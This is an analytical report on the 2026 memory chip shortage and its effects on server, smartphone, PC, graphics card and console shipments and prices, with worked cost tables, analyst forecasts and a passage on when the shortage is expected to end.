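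IDC's data cover the second quarter, which can differ a lot from the full year that TrendForce forecast. The two firms may also count large systems differently. For example, a GB300 rack contains 18 trays of processors, and a researcher could count it as one server or as 18. The estimate that the whole cut came from general servers accurately describes TrendForce's forecast, but IDC's data do not confirm that the market developed that way.

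TrendForce expected more advanced chipmaking capacity to ease the shortages in 2027 and allow general servers to rebound. MIC forecasts that total server shipments will grow 12.4% that year, about the same rate as IDC expects for 2026, so MIC does not seem to expect makers to clear a large backlog quickly. Stolarski and colleagues add that limited power and cooling and unfinished buildings were also beginning to limit how fast customers could install AI servers, problems that more chips would not fix.

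## The effect on smartphones

Higher memory prices made phones more expensive to build in 2026, and makers shipped fewer of them. Shipments fell 22% in the third quarter from a year earlier, the steepest quarterly fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Cheap phones were affected most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost.

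### From the memory price to the shop price

A phone's bill of materials adds up what the maker pays for all its parts. The shop price also has to cover assembly, transport, the maker's profit and the retailer's margin. When memory becomes more expensive, the maker can accept less profit, raise the price or change the phone.

Counterpoint Research has tracked how much of a cheap phone's parts cost goes on memory (DRAM and NAND flash combined). *메모리값 급등에 저가폰 부품원가 비중 54%⋯1년 새 2.7배 ↑* (황, 2026) reports that this share rose from 20% in the third quarter of 2025 to 54% by November 2026. *Memory Price Surge Triggers Shifts in Smartphone BOM Structure* (Counterpoint Research, 2026) gives 43% for the first quarter of 2026, for a phone with 6 GB of DRAM, 128 GB of storage and a wholesale price below $200.

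The table converts these shares into dollars for a phone whose parts cost $100 in the third quarter of 2025. Assuming the other parts still cost $80, the total is $80 divided by their share of the cost.

| Cheap phone | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory's share of parts cost | 20% | 43% | 54% |
| Memory | $20 | $60 | $94 |
| Other parts | $80 | $80 | $80 |
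| All parts | $100 | $140 | $174 |

The 74% increase is close to a separate estimate in Counterpoint Research's *Reshuffling the BoM* (2026) of a 70% rise for cheap phones over the year to the second quarter. If this phone used to sell for $150, its parts alone now cost more than that. A maker that passed on only the extra $74 would charge about $224.

For an expensive phone, Counterpoint Research's *Accessible Flagship Smartphones Might be the Best Value for Consumers in 2026* (2026) uses a model that sells to retailers for $800, with 16 gigabytes of DRAM and 512 gigabytes of storage. Memory's share of its parts cost had tripled in a year to as much as 40%, and Counterpoint expected the parts to cost at least $150 more by mid-2026 than in early 2025. If memory caused the whole increase, the parts went from about $338 to $488, and the memory among them from $45 to $195:

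45 / 338 = 13% and 195 / 488 = 40%

Counterpoint expected the higher cost of parts to add more than $200, or at least 25%, to the shop price. In dollars, the cost of parts rose twice as much for the expensive phone as for the cheap one, but the cheap phone's price must rise by about 50% just to cover its parts.

Reports in April 2026 put memory at about 20% of a cheap phone's manufacturing cost and rising towards nearly 40%. According to Counterpoint's figures, this was already out of date: memory's share was 20% in the third quarter of 2025 and had passed 40% by March 2026. The difference can't be explained by manufacturing cost including assembly as well as parts, because that lowers memory's share only a little, not by half.

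Other firms' estimates are higher. IDC's *Smartphone Market Insights* (2026) put memory at more than 65% of parts cost for low-end phones in the second quarter. The research firm Omdia put it at 59% for phones under $400 and 64% for those under $100 in the first quarter, according to Android Authority. The firms probably assume different phones and memory prices, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

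### IDC's forecasts and the measured results

IDC forecast almost no change in phone shipments for 2026 until February, when it predicted the largest fall ever. All the figures in the table are forecasts. The first four rows come from IDC's own releases: *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Grow 1.5% in 2025* (Popal, Reith and Scarsella, 2025), *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13% in 2026* (Popal and Jeronimo, 2026), *Worldwide Smartphone Market to Decline 13.9% in 2026* (IDC, 2026) and *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). The December figures come from news reports of IDC's latest forecast.

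| Date of forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Change from 2025 | Average price in 2026 | Change in shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2025 (IDC's "November forecast") | About 1.24 billion (implied) | −0.9% | $465 | Not given |
| 26 February 2026 | 1.1 billion | −12.9% | $523 | +2% |
| 26 May 2026 | 1.09 billion | −13.9% | $550 | −1.1% |
| 26 August 2026 | Just over 1 billion | −16.7% | $581 | About −3% (implied) |
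| 2 December 2026 | 1.09 billion | −14.0% | $586 | −12.6% |

IDC raised its smartphone price forecast with each update, by 26% in total. Memory was the main reason, but in May IDC also cited higher oil and transport costs, which it blamed on the war between the United States and Iran.

The decline in smartphone shipments was mild at first. Shipments fell 5.5% in the first quarter, according to TechInsights' *Preliminary Q1 2026 Smartphone Shipments* (2026), and 7.4% in the second, to 276.3 million, according to IDC. In July, phone makers thought the decline for the year might narrow to a single-digit percentage (Wang (2026), *Memory price surge may soften 2026 smartphone shipment declines*). The third-quarter figures made that very unlikely. IDC's preliminary count was 255.3 million phones, and Counterpoint estimated a fall of 20%, to the lowest third-quarter level since 2012 (Rojas (2026),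 *Memory chip costs drive smartphone shipments to 14-year low*).

Even that fall was smaller than IDC's August forecast implied. IDC had expected shipments to fall 27.2% in the second half of the year. Since they fell 22% in the third quarter, they would have had to fall about 32% in the fourth to match the forecast, assuming the two quarters were of similar size in 2025. This helps explain why IDC forecast a better 2026 in December than it had in August.

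The improvement may not reflect stronger demand. Shipments count phones that enter distribution, even if they sit unsold in shops. IDC reported in October that some makers had raised production plans because they expected parts to be scarcer in 2027. It warned that weak demand could leave these makers with unsold stock. In China, phone sales to consumers fell 22% during the Double 11 shopping festival in November, according to 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026). Any shipments that makers brought forward from 2027 to 2026 would also reduce the total for 2027, the year for which IDC cut its forecast most.

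Forecasters disagree about 2027. IDC expects 953 million phones, but in November Counterpoint forecast a fall of 6%, about half as steep as IDC's. Omdia's forecast of a 0.9% decline dates from June, before the worst quarter.

### The decline of phones under $200

IDC counted 533 million phones under $200 in 2025, about 42% of the market. It now expects about 180 million in 2027, or 19%, down from an earlier forecast of 285 million, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). 凤凰网 also gives 285 million as the earlier forecast for 2027, but *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) assigns that figure to 2026.

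Together with the market totals, these figures imply that shipments of phones above $200 will grow:

| | 2025 | 2027, forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $200 | 533 million | 180 million | −353 million |
| $200 and above | 734 million | 773 million | +39 million |
| All phones | 1,267 million | 953 million | −314 million |

The drop in cheap phones is therefore larger than the drop in the whole market. Some of the 353 million phones missing from the cheap category will still be on sale at a higher price, like the $150 phone in the example, which now has to cost $224. Others will not be sold, because makers stop producing them or buyers keep their old phones. IDC's figures do not separate these cases.

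The shift also makes the average price a poor guide to what a given phone costs. If a shop sells one phone at $150 and one at $650, its average price is $400. If it stops stocking the cheaper phone, the average rises to $650, even though the other phone still costs the same. IDC expects the average to rise 28.7% in 2026. By September, shop prices of existing models had risen about 15%, and new models cost 25% more than those launched a year before, according to iClarified's *Existing Smartphone Prices Rise 15% in 2026 as Memory Costs Drive Hikes* (2026). The rest of the increase in the average probably comes from the loss of cheap models.

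The cheapest phones are disappearing from the market fastest. IDC counted 173 million phones under $100 in 2025, and shipments in this price range fell almost 60% in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier. In February, Popal and Jeronimo called this part of the market "permanently uneconomical" because they expected memory to stay more expensive than before, even after prices stabilized.

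"Permanently" may be too strong, because the conclusion depends on memory prices, which IDC has had trouble predicting. In February it expected them to stabilize by mid-2027, and in August it expected them to keep rising until at least 2028. Forecasts for phone memory also conflict. 황 reports that Counterpoint expects mobile DRAM prices to jump in early 2027, while GeekRadar cites a TrendForce analysis that the price of an older type used in cheap phones could fall sooner than expected, partly because phone makers are cutting production. Lower prices could make some cheap phones profitable again, though prices would have to fall a long way to return to their 2025 level.

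### Why Apple gained and Xiaomi lost

TechInsights found that Apple's shipments rose 9% in the first quarter, while shipments fell 13.5% at Realme and 15.8% at Transsion, a Chinese company that sells many cheap phones in Africa. The gap was wider in the second quarter, according to IDC's final counts.

| Maker | Second quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 58.0 million | 62.7 million | +8.1% |
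| Apple | 48.5 million | 55.7 million | +14.9% |
| Xiaomi | 42.4 million | 31.2 million | −26.4% |
| OPPO | 34.9 million | 28.9 million | −17.1% |
| vivo | 26.3 million | 21.2 million | −19.6% |
| Others | 88.2 million | 76.6 million | −13.1% |

Xiaomi's loss of 11.2 million phones equals about half the market's net decline. Apple and Samsung gained 11.9 million between them.

Price range explains much of this. Apple sells mostly expensive phones, so it can absorb part of a cost increase and still make money. In the $800 example, the maker still has more than $300 left after paying for parts, even at the old price. Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo depend heavily on phones under $200, which made little profit to begin with. Part of Xiaomi's fall was deliberate, since IDC says the company cut its cheap models to protect its profits.

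Supply contracts mattered too. Apple secured its memory early, according to IDC, and so did Samsung. TechInsights attributes the heavy losses of Transsion and Realme partly to their reliance on DRAM from the open market, where prices were higher than under contract. When cheap brands raised their prices, the price gap to an iPhone or a Samsung narrowed, and more buyers chose the better-known brand, often on credit.

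Some of Apple's gain may be temporary, because buyers who feared price increases bought early, according to IDC. Samsung's market share also grew in the third quarter, but its phone unit lost money.

Huawei, which sells mainly in China, was an exception to the pattern of expensive brands winning. It increased shipments by 19.9% in the second quarter by holding prices steady and offering more models across the price range while its Android rivals' phones became more expensive. A maker willing to accept a lower profit on each phone could therefore still find plenty of buyers for cheaper models.

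### Higher prices, weaker phones and fewer models

Phone makers at first absorbed some of their higher costs. Counterpoint reported in March that Samsung charged 10% more for the Galaxy S26 than for the S25, and that Xiaomi launched the Xiaomi 17 at the same price as the Xiaomi 15. Phone memory prices then rose by more than 80% in the second quarter, in which Counterpoint had expected memory prices to rise by about 20%. By July, it expected profit margins on top models to stay slightly below 2025 levels even after price increases.

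Storage adds further to the cost of the most expensive versions. Counterpoint estimated that the parts of an iPhone 18 Pro Max with 1 terabyte of storage would cost nearly $300 more than those of its predecessor. It expected makers to vary their price increases by storage size, and some to use cheaper types of NAND flash.

Makers can put less memory in cheaper phones. Sohail's *Smartphone Bill Of Materials Could Rise By Up To 25%* mentions an early report that entry-level models might return to 4 gigabytes of DRAM, and that some makers might bring back the memory card slot so buyers could add storage. Going from 6 gigabytes to 4 cuts DRAM by a third but saves no storage, and the phone can keep fewer apps open. 황 reports that some smaller makers were considering recycled memory or lower-grade chips.

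Phone makers also saved on other parts. Counterpoint found that better processors and cameras had become less common in mid-range phones. IDC reported that, to stay under $200, several Chinese brands repackaged older models or sold versions limited to 4G networks. Buyers may therefore get a worse phone for the same price, which price statistics can fail to show.

When other measures weren't enough, phone makers dropped models. Carl Pei, chief executive of the phone maker Nothing, said in June that memory made up more than half of a phone's hardware cost, according to TechSpot's *Nothing CEO warns memory costs now exceed 50% of smartphone's hardware bill* (2026). At that level, removing a camera or using a cheaper screen saves too little to offset the cost of memory.

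### Buyers in poorer countries

Shipments are falling most where cheap phones make up most of the market. In May, IDC forecast that they would drop 23% in the Middle East and Africa in 2026, 14% in Asia outside China and Japan, and 6.3% in North America, where 60% of phones shipped in the first quarter cost more than $800. For 2027 it expects another fall of 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa, against 4.5% in Western Europe. If both forecasts for the Middle East and Africa are right, makers will ship about 38% fewer phones there in 2027 than in 2025:

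0.77 × 0.799 = 0.615

Buyers in richer countries can often pay for a phone in instalments. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith note that long-term, interest-free payment plans are more common in markets such as the United States and Britain. Someone who pays cash for a $150 phone has to find the extra $74 at once, buy a weaker model or wait.

The regional averages don't show the large differences within each region. Sales of phones that cost retailers $700–999 grew 54% in the Middle East and Africa in 2025, according to Counterpoint, so the region also has many buyers who can afford expensive models. People who would have bought a phone for less than $100, including first-time buyers, are the most likely to go without one.

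Omdia expected demand to fall sharply in Latin America as well, and expected small local and regional makers to replace global brands as sellers of the cheapest phones, according to 凤凰网's *Omdia：2026年智能手机平均售价将涨21%至565美元* (2026). These makers face the same memory prices but have less bargaining power, so they will probably sell fewer or weaker phones than the brands they replace. Omdia expected global brands to stay cautious about very cheap models even once memory costs begin to ease, according to TelecomLead's *Global Smartphone Market to Shrink by 152 mn Units in 2026*.

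Falling shipments do not measure how many people have lost access to a phone, because IDC's quarterly counts exclude refurbished phones and many owners are keeping their current phones longer. Refurbished phones and longer use both reduce the immediate harm, but old phones eventually stop receiving software updates, and longer use does not help people who have never owned a smartphone.

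## The effect on PCs, graphics cards and game consoles

PC makers ran short of memory and processors in 2026. Shipments held up in the first half of the year because computer makers and shops bought stock before prices rose, but shipments fell 20% in the third quarter. People who build or upgrade their own PCs faced some of the steepest price increases, because they buy memory separately and pay the full increase directly.

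### How the shortages raised the cost of a laptop

Memory became far more expensive, while processors mainly became harder to get. Early in the year, Intel was allocating more of its wafers to server chips, and typical waits for CPUs reached 8–12 weeks. A laptop maker that had secured memory could still miss a delivery date because it lacked processors.

DRAM and NAND flash normally make up 10–18% of the cost of a laptop's parts, according to Borecraft's *Memory crunch is breaking notebook seasonality*. If a laptop's parts cost $500 at the end of 2025, memory at 15% would account for $75 of that, and this example assumes another $100 for the processor. By mid-2026, contract prices for conventional DRAM had roughly tripled. TrendForce's forecasts, compounded, put NAND flash prices at 2.6 to 2.8 times their earlier level. PC processors cost about 10% more.

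| Parts of one laptop | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM and NAND flash | $75 | $225 |
| Processor | $100 | $110 |
| Everything else | $325 | $325 |
| Total | $500 | $660 |

Memory accounts for $150 of the extra $160. If memory had started at 10% of the parts cost, the new total would be $610, and at 18% it would be $690, so the increase is between 22% and 38%. IDC found that second-quarter prices rose 47% for DRAM and 63% for NAND flash, less than TrendForce had forecast, according to TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). With IDC's figures, the laptop's parts would cost about $625 to $655.

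Shop prices rose by similar percentages. DoNews' *2026年Q2全球PC出货量同比下降3.6%* reports Omdia's findings that mainstream PC lines cost 20–40% more in the second quarter than a year earlier, and that over half of the business customers who buy through resellers had postponed replacing their PCs. The article is an automatically generated summary, but its shipment figures match Omdia's own release. If the laptop in the example sold for $800 and its maker passed on only the extra $160, the price would rise by 20%. To keep the same percentage margin, the maker would have to charge 32% more.

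Cheap laptops have the least room to absorb rising memory prices. IDC's *Higher ASPs, lower unit volumes* (February 2026) states that "the math simply does not work" for a $400 laptop when memory prices rise so fast. IDC expected makers to drop such models or sell them with less memory and storage, probably at higher prices.

Having less memory also makes "AI PCs" less capable. PC makers had been promoting these machines, which have a special processor for running AI models on the PC itself, in the hope of persuading people to upgrade. The models need a lot of memory, so a laptop with less can run only smaller ones, however good its processor is.

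### IDC's forecasts for 2026 and 2027

In November 2025, IDC expected PC shipments to fall slightly in 2026. It has since lowered the forecast several times.

| Date of forecast | Shipments in 2026 | Shipments in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −2.4% | Not given |
| December 2025 | −5% or −9%, in two scenarios | Not given |
| 26 February and 12 March 2026 | −11.3% | About flat |
| 2 June 2026 | −11.3% | Not given |
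| Early December 2026 | −13.9%, to 255 million | −11.2%, to 227 million |

The December 2025 scenarios come from Tom's Hardware's *IDC warns PC market could shrink up to 9% in 2026*, and the latest figures come from 新浪科技's *IDC：2026年全球PC出货量2.55亿台，同比下降13.9%* (2026). IDC gave the 11.3% forecast in its February article, but news reports usually date it to March, when Ubrani and Reith (2026) announced it in the press release *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3% as Memory Shortages*.

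The latest forecast implies that makers shipped about 296 million PCs in 2025 (255 / 0.861). On that basis, the November 2025 forecast was about 34 million machines too high. IDC expects 2027 shipments to be the lowest since 2005 and about 23% below 2025. It predicts a 4% recovery in 2028, which would leave shipments about 20% below 2025.

IDC was also slow to see how far prices would rise. In December 2025 its pessimistic case had average PC prices going up by 6–8%, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*. In March, Ubrani and Reith forecast that PC sales would grow 1.6% in value, to $274 billion, while the number of machines fell 11.3%. The average price would then rise about 15%:

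1.016 / 0.887 = 1.145

They expected tablet shipments to fall 7.6% and sales value to grow 3.9%, which implies an average price about 12% higher. As with phones, part of each increase comes from cheap models disappearing. In *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops*, Brecher (2026) takes IDC's December forecast to mean that laptops could cost up to 30% more in 2027.

TrendForce lowered its forecast for laptops even faster. According to Borecraft, TrendForce's forecast at the end of December 2025 was a fall of 5.4%, which it changed to 9.4% in January and 14.8% by late March. Borecraft also gives 14.8% as the expected fall from the fourth quarter to the first, so Borecraft may have confused two numbers.

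### Why shipments held up and then fell

| Quarter of 2026 | IDC | Omdia |
|---|---|---|
| First | 65.6 million (+2.5%) | Not given |
| Second | 68.2 million (−4.9%), later revised to a fall of 3.8% | 65.7 million (−3.6%) |
| Third | 62.7 million (−20.1%) | 58.1 million (−21.2%) |
| Fourth, forecast | −20% (June) | −24% (October) |

每日经济新闻's *机构：二季度全球PC出货量下滑4.9%* (2026) carried the first-quarter figure in a headline. The figure is probably IDC's, since IDC described the second-quarter fall as the first after nine quarters of growth. Omdia (2026) published its second-quarter count in July, and 钛媒体's *机构：随着提前采购需求减弱，2026年第三季度全球PC出货量下滑21%* (2026) reported Omdia's third-quarter figures. The two firms' counts differ by several million machines a quarter, but they agree on when shipments began to fall.

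As with phones, shipments include unsold stock, so they can rise while customers are buying less. PC makers started shipping more in late 2025, when they saw memory prices climbing, and distributors filled their warehouses before the next price increase. By the third quarter, distributors were selling the PCs they already had instead of ordering more. IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) reports that shipments fell 9.1% from the second quarter to the third, although they usually rise between those quarters.

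A longer period gives a fairer picture of demand. With IDC's revised second-quarter figure, shipments in the first half were within 1% of the previous year's, but over the first nine months they were about 8% lower. Neither the stable first half nor the 20% fall is therefore a good measure of how much demand had weakened. Early buying also affects the nine-month comparison, because some machines that would normally have shipped in early 2026 shipped in late 2025.

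IDC's December forecast leaves about 58 million PCs for the fourth quarter. That would be roughly 30% fewer than its figures imply for the same quarter of 2025, a steeper fall than either firm had predicted. The 30% is approximate because IDC may have revised its earlier counts, but a large fall is likely because many buyers brought purchases forward into late 2025.

Businesses and governments kept buying for longer than consumers in some countries. Shipments in China fell only 1.6% in the second quarter, which 每日经济新闻 attributes to strong orders from government and large companies. In the United States, Omdia (2026) found that shipments fell 7.0% in the first quarter and grew 1.0% in the second. It still expected them to fall 10.7% for the year.

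In July, *PC Market Runs Low on RAM to Grow* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026) reported that PC makers were charging more for each machine, which raised their revenue even as shipments fell. Apple did better than its rivals in volume, with shipments up 15.9% in the second quarter, to 7.3 million.

Overstocked shops may offer discounts for a while, but IDC did not expect prices to fall back near their level of a year earlier.

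### Shop prices for memory and drives

The American hardware review outlet Gamers Nexus compared average prices from samples of shop listings in September 2025 and September 2026, and *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) gives the results. A kit is a set of memory modules sold together. NVMe and SATA are two ways of connecting a solid-state drive, and NVMe is faster.

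| Product | Change in a year | New price as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| DDR5 kit, 32 gigabytes | +363% | 4.6 |
| DDR4 kit, 32 gigabytes | +294% | 3.9 |
| SATA drive, 2 terabytes | +183% | 2.8 |
| NVMe drive, 2 terabytes | +137% | 2.4 |

They also found that 64-gigabyte DDR5 kits had gone from $240 to $1,300–$1,400, an increase of 442% to 483%, though they report only the higher figure, as an approximation. A 4-terabyte Samsung drive that they had bought for $390 in 2024 cost $1,100, a rise of 182%, not the 254% they report.

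These are asking prices, and a listing does not show how many people paid them. Extreme examples are especially weak evidence. Burke and colleagues found a third-party seller asking $6,800 for 128 gigabytes of server memory similar to a set they had bought for $1,060 in 2024. The original product was no longer on sale, so there was no ordinary shop price to compare.

### Why shop prices and contract prices rose by different amounts

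The shop price of a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit rose 363% in a year, while contract prices rose 58–63% in one quarter. Most of the difference comes from the length of the period. According to TrendForce's figures, conventional DRAM contract prices rose to 5.0 to 5.7 times their earlier level over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The shop price rose somewhat less, to about 4.6 times its earlier level.

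A kit's price also includes a circuit board, assembly, transport and the shop's margin, and these costs do not rise with the price of DRAM. If a $100 kit contains $80 of chips and the chips become 5.3 times as expensive, the kit costs 4.4 times as much, assuming the other $20 stays the same:

(80 × 5.3) + 20 = 444

Prices should rise more for larger memory kits, because chips make up more of their price. The Gamers Nexus figures fit this, with 64-gigabyte DDR5 kits selling for 5.4–5.8 times their old price and 32-gigabyte kits for 4.6 times. Solid-state drives contain a controller chip as well as memory, which helps explain their smaller price increase.

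Shops can also sell modules they bought months earlier, and module makers may have paid contract prices, spot prices or a mixture. At late November's spot price, the DDR5 chips for a 64-gigabyte kit would cost about $1,930, well above September's shop price for the whole kit. Sellers who have to restock at spot prices would lose money at September's shop prices, so shop prices may not have peaked then.

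Contract prices also gave shoppers little reason to expect cheaper memory. Rojas reports that by October, the average contract price of a basic DDR4 chip for PCs had risen for 19 months in a row.

### Graphics cards and GDDR7

A graphics card is a separate circuit board that holds a GPU and its memory. The GPU has to read and write images many times a second, so it needs faster memory than a CPU. Most of NVIDIA's RTX 50 cards for gamers use GDDR7 memory, which TrendForce estimates takes 1.7 times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM.

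NVIDIA's accelerators need far more memory than its gaming cards. A GPU in the GB300 rack has 288 gigabytes of HBM, while many of the better gaming cards have 16 gigabytes of GDDR7. With TrendForce's ratio of four for HBM, one accelerator uses as much wafer capacity for memory as about 42 gaming cards:

(288 × 4) / (16 × 1.7) = 42

The more widely quoted ratio of three gives 32. NVIDIA's HBM orders compete with its own gaming cards for memory makers' wafers, though the memory makers decide how to use them.

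Some of NVIDIA's professional products compete with its gaming cards for GDDR7 memory. The RTX PRO 6000, a card for workstations and servers, has 96 gigabytes, as much as six 16-gigabyte gaming cards. Professional buyers pay much more per card, so when GDDR7 is scarce, NVIDIA earns more by using it in professional cards. The supply of GPU chips probably limits gaming card production less than it did before, because NVIDIA's newest accelerators have moved to a 3nm process while its RTX 50 cards use an older TSMC process.

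Memory prices also affect which graphics cards are worth making. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price, 16 gigabytes cost about $54 in the third quarter of 2025 and about $243 a year later. GDDR7 is priced separately, so this is only a rough guide, but an extra $190 is a much larger share of the price of a cheap card than of a top one. A manufacturer can save about half the memory cost by selling an 8-gigabyte version, but that version runs some newer games poorly at high settings.

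Switching to older memory is harder because the GPU contains the circuits that control the memory, and most designs work with only one type. The older GDDR6 was also getting harder to buy as its suppliers left the market. Burke and colleagues list graphics cards, memory and drives among the products whose prices were still rising in September.

### Price rises for consoles and other devices

Console makers have fewer ways to cope with a memory shortage than PC makers. Developers write games for a fixed amount of memory, so Sony and Microsoft cannot sell a PlayStation 5 or an Xbox with less. Both consoles use GDDR6, a type of graphics memory. Console makers usually cut prices as a model ages and its parts become cheaper, but in 2026 they raised prices.

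| Product | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox, 512-gigabyte models | 1 August 2026 | +$100 |
| Xbox, 1-terabyte models | 1 August 2026 | +$150 |
| Xbox, 2-terabyte model | Announced with the August increases | Discontinued |
| PlayStation 5 | Year to September 2026 | Two increases |
| Nintendo Switch 2 | By September 2026 | Higher list price |
| Apple computers, tablets, speakers, TV box and headset | By September 2026 | Higher prices |
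| Amazon speakers, e-readers, TV sticks and routers | By September 2026 | Higher prices |

Burke and colleagues collected all of these. Microsoft gave the most detailed explanation, saying that the prices of console memory and storage had "increased by more than 2.5x" and that it expected them to double again by the fall of 2027. Memory would then cost at least five times as much as before, so the August increases may not be the last.

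Microsoft's price increases look roughly in line with the rise in its costs. If 16 gigabytes of console memory cost $54 before the shortage, a rise to 2.5 times that price would add about $80, not counting any increase in the cost of storage. However, Microsoft does not publish what it pays, and its contract prices may differ a lot from the market average.

Despite its buying power, Apple stopped absorbing the full increase in memory costs and raised prices on both cheap and expensive products, including the MacBook Neo and the Vision Pro headset. On his last earnings call as chief executive, Tim Cook told analysts that Apple had raised prices "reluctantly" and compared the memory market to a "100-year flood".

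### The end of Crucial and the charge of abandoning consumers

On 3 December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, its consumer brand of memory modules and solid-state drives. It said it would keep shipping Crucial products until February 2026 and honor their warranties. Micron said that AI data centers had caused a surge in demand and that leaving the consumer business would improve supply for its larger customers in faster-growing markets.

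Micron can sell the same memory to cloud providers, PC makers and other customers, so the closure did not reduce the world's supply of chips. But shoppers lost a brand that made its own chips, and have to rely more on module companies that buy theirs from Micron and its competitors.

Burke and colleagues accuse the memory makers of diverting supply from the public to a few very large customers. They argue the makers' long-term agreements are meant to prevent the periodic slumps in which consumers used to get cheap memory. They also point out that cloud providers can gain twice, because companies that cannot afford their own servers may rent them instead, as Amazon expects.

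Responding to a similar concern on an earnings call, Samsung said it planned to commit about 60–70% of its capacity to long-term contracts and keep enough for customers without them. It also said these contracts would make its business more stable, after past booms and slumps driven by demand for consumer products. Smaller companies and phone and PC makers without contracts would all have to compete for the remaining 30–40%.

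Sales figures support the critics most clearly for products that people buy separately. SanDisk's consumer revenue was already down 5% from a year earlier in the results that Burke and colleagues cite, before the steeper fall in its latest quarter. If its prices had risen as much as those of the 2-terabyte NVMe drives in the Gamers Nexus sample, the volume it sold to consumers had fallen by about 60%:

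0.95 / 2.37 = 0.40

SanDisk also sells memory cards and USB sticks, whose prices may have risen less, so the true fall in volume could be smaller. Some of the fall also reflects people deciding not to buy at the new prices rather than being refused supply.

The charge that Micron is abandoning consumers is weaker for memory inside phones and PCs. Micron's unit for those devices had a gross margin of 90% in the September quarter, as high as any other part of the company, so Micron has little reason to give up those customers. Most of them, however, are device makers that buy in bulk and pass the cost on.

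Chinese companies could fill part of the gap. Burke and colleagues report that YMTC has overtaken Kioxia, Micron and SanDisk to become one of the three largest makers of NAND flash by shipments, and that CXMT has also been growing quickly. Both sell memory for consumer products, but the US government has resisted their entry into the American market.

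## When the memory shortage is expected to end

In late 2026, forecasts for the end of the memory shortage ranged from early 2028 to 2030 or later. Market research firms mostly gave earlier dates than the memory makers. SK Hynix and Samsung were forecasting whether they could fill customers' orders, whereas TrendForce was forecasting contract prices, which can stop rising while memory is still scarce.

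### What SK Hynix and Samsung expect

In October, SK Hynix said it expected the shortage to last through 2030, Nam reports. It argued that building more factories would not increase supply proportionally (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). HBM takes up a growing share of production, and moving to a newer generation of DRAM adds fewer bits per wafer than it used to.

SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in July that the industry was heading for its worst shortage ever in 2027, according to TrendForce's *SK Group Chairman Says Abnormal Memory Prices Should Fall* (2026). Chey Tae-won, who chairs both SK Hynix and the SK Group conglomerate, expected the gap between supply and demand to widen. He forecast that demand for AI chips would grow by 60–100% in 2027 and the memory market by at least 50–60%, while few companies were adding much supply. The 50–60% may include higher prices, because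 SK Hynix's finance chief said in October that the DRAM demand that suppliers could meet would grow by only about 25%.

Chey also called memory prices abnormally high and said they should fall. He warned memory makers against limiting production to protect prices, saying this would attract new competitors and government intervention. His remarks have some credibility because they conflict with SK Hynix's short-term interest, although he also heads South Korea's chamber of commerce, which represents both buyers and sellers of memory.

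Samsung expects supply to stay tight through 2028. It argued that even a sharp rise in investment in 2027 would add little output in 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자 "메모리 공급난 2028년에도 지속"…HBM4E·HBM5도 변수*. The next two generations of HBM will also have larger chips with more layers of wiring, so each gigabyte will take up more of a wafer. But Samsung said it based its 2028 forecast on the views of market research firms, so the forecast is not independent evidence. Within a month, TrendForce forecast that prices would fall in 2028.

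The two companies gain from customers who expect a long shortage, and they also influence the outcome they are forecasting. TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (December 2025) relayed a Korean report that both companies had told investment banks they would expand cautiously. Together they held about 70% of the DRAM market, and their caution led some observers to expect high prices beyond 2028.

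Memory supply can still grow quickly at times. For example, SK Hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, according to *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영* (박, 2026). If the company makes a little over a quarter of the world's DRAM, that would add about 7% to world supply in three months.

### What outside researchers expect

In March, Counterpoint's MS Hwang said that some analysts expected the shortage to last through 2030, but thought 2028 would probably be the turning point, as many new factories increased production (Hwang, 2026, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*). New factories produce little at first, so buyers could still be short of memory for part of 2028. In November, Counterpoint expected prices to stabilize around mid-2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026).

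The view of Deloitte, a consulting firm that doesn't sell memory, is closer to SK Hynix's. Deloitte's *Why memory chip crunch is greater than expected* (2026) says that companies often need three to five years to build a memory factory and scale up production. GamesBeat's *RAMageddon* (2026) carries the same text under a headline that puts the end of the shortage in 2029 or 2030. Those build times explain why supply will be slow to grow, but demand could weaken before the factories open.

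Investors have begun to prepare for that possibility. In late November, Goldman Sachs sharply cut its target share prices for Samsung and SK Hynix, even though it thought 2027 could be the tightest year for DRAM supply in 15 years, according to headlines in 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026). Share prices depend on profits several years ahead, so a bank that expects a very strong 2027 can still lower its targets because of 2028.

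None of these forecasters has a good record this far ahead. In late 2024, TrendForce expected DRAM prices excluding HBM to fall by 3–8% in one quarter and 8–13% in the next, according to Asia Business Daily's *Even Including HBM... Overall DRAM Prices May Drop Up to 5%*. A year later, those prices were rising by about 50% in a single quarter. In October 2025, SK Hynix expected the HBM shortage to last through 2027, Asia Business Daily reported. It now expects the shortage of memory as a whole to last three years longer than that.

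### TrendForce's two scenarios for DRAM

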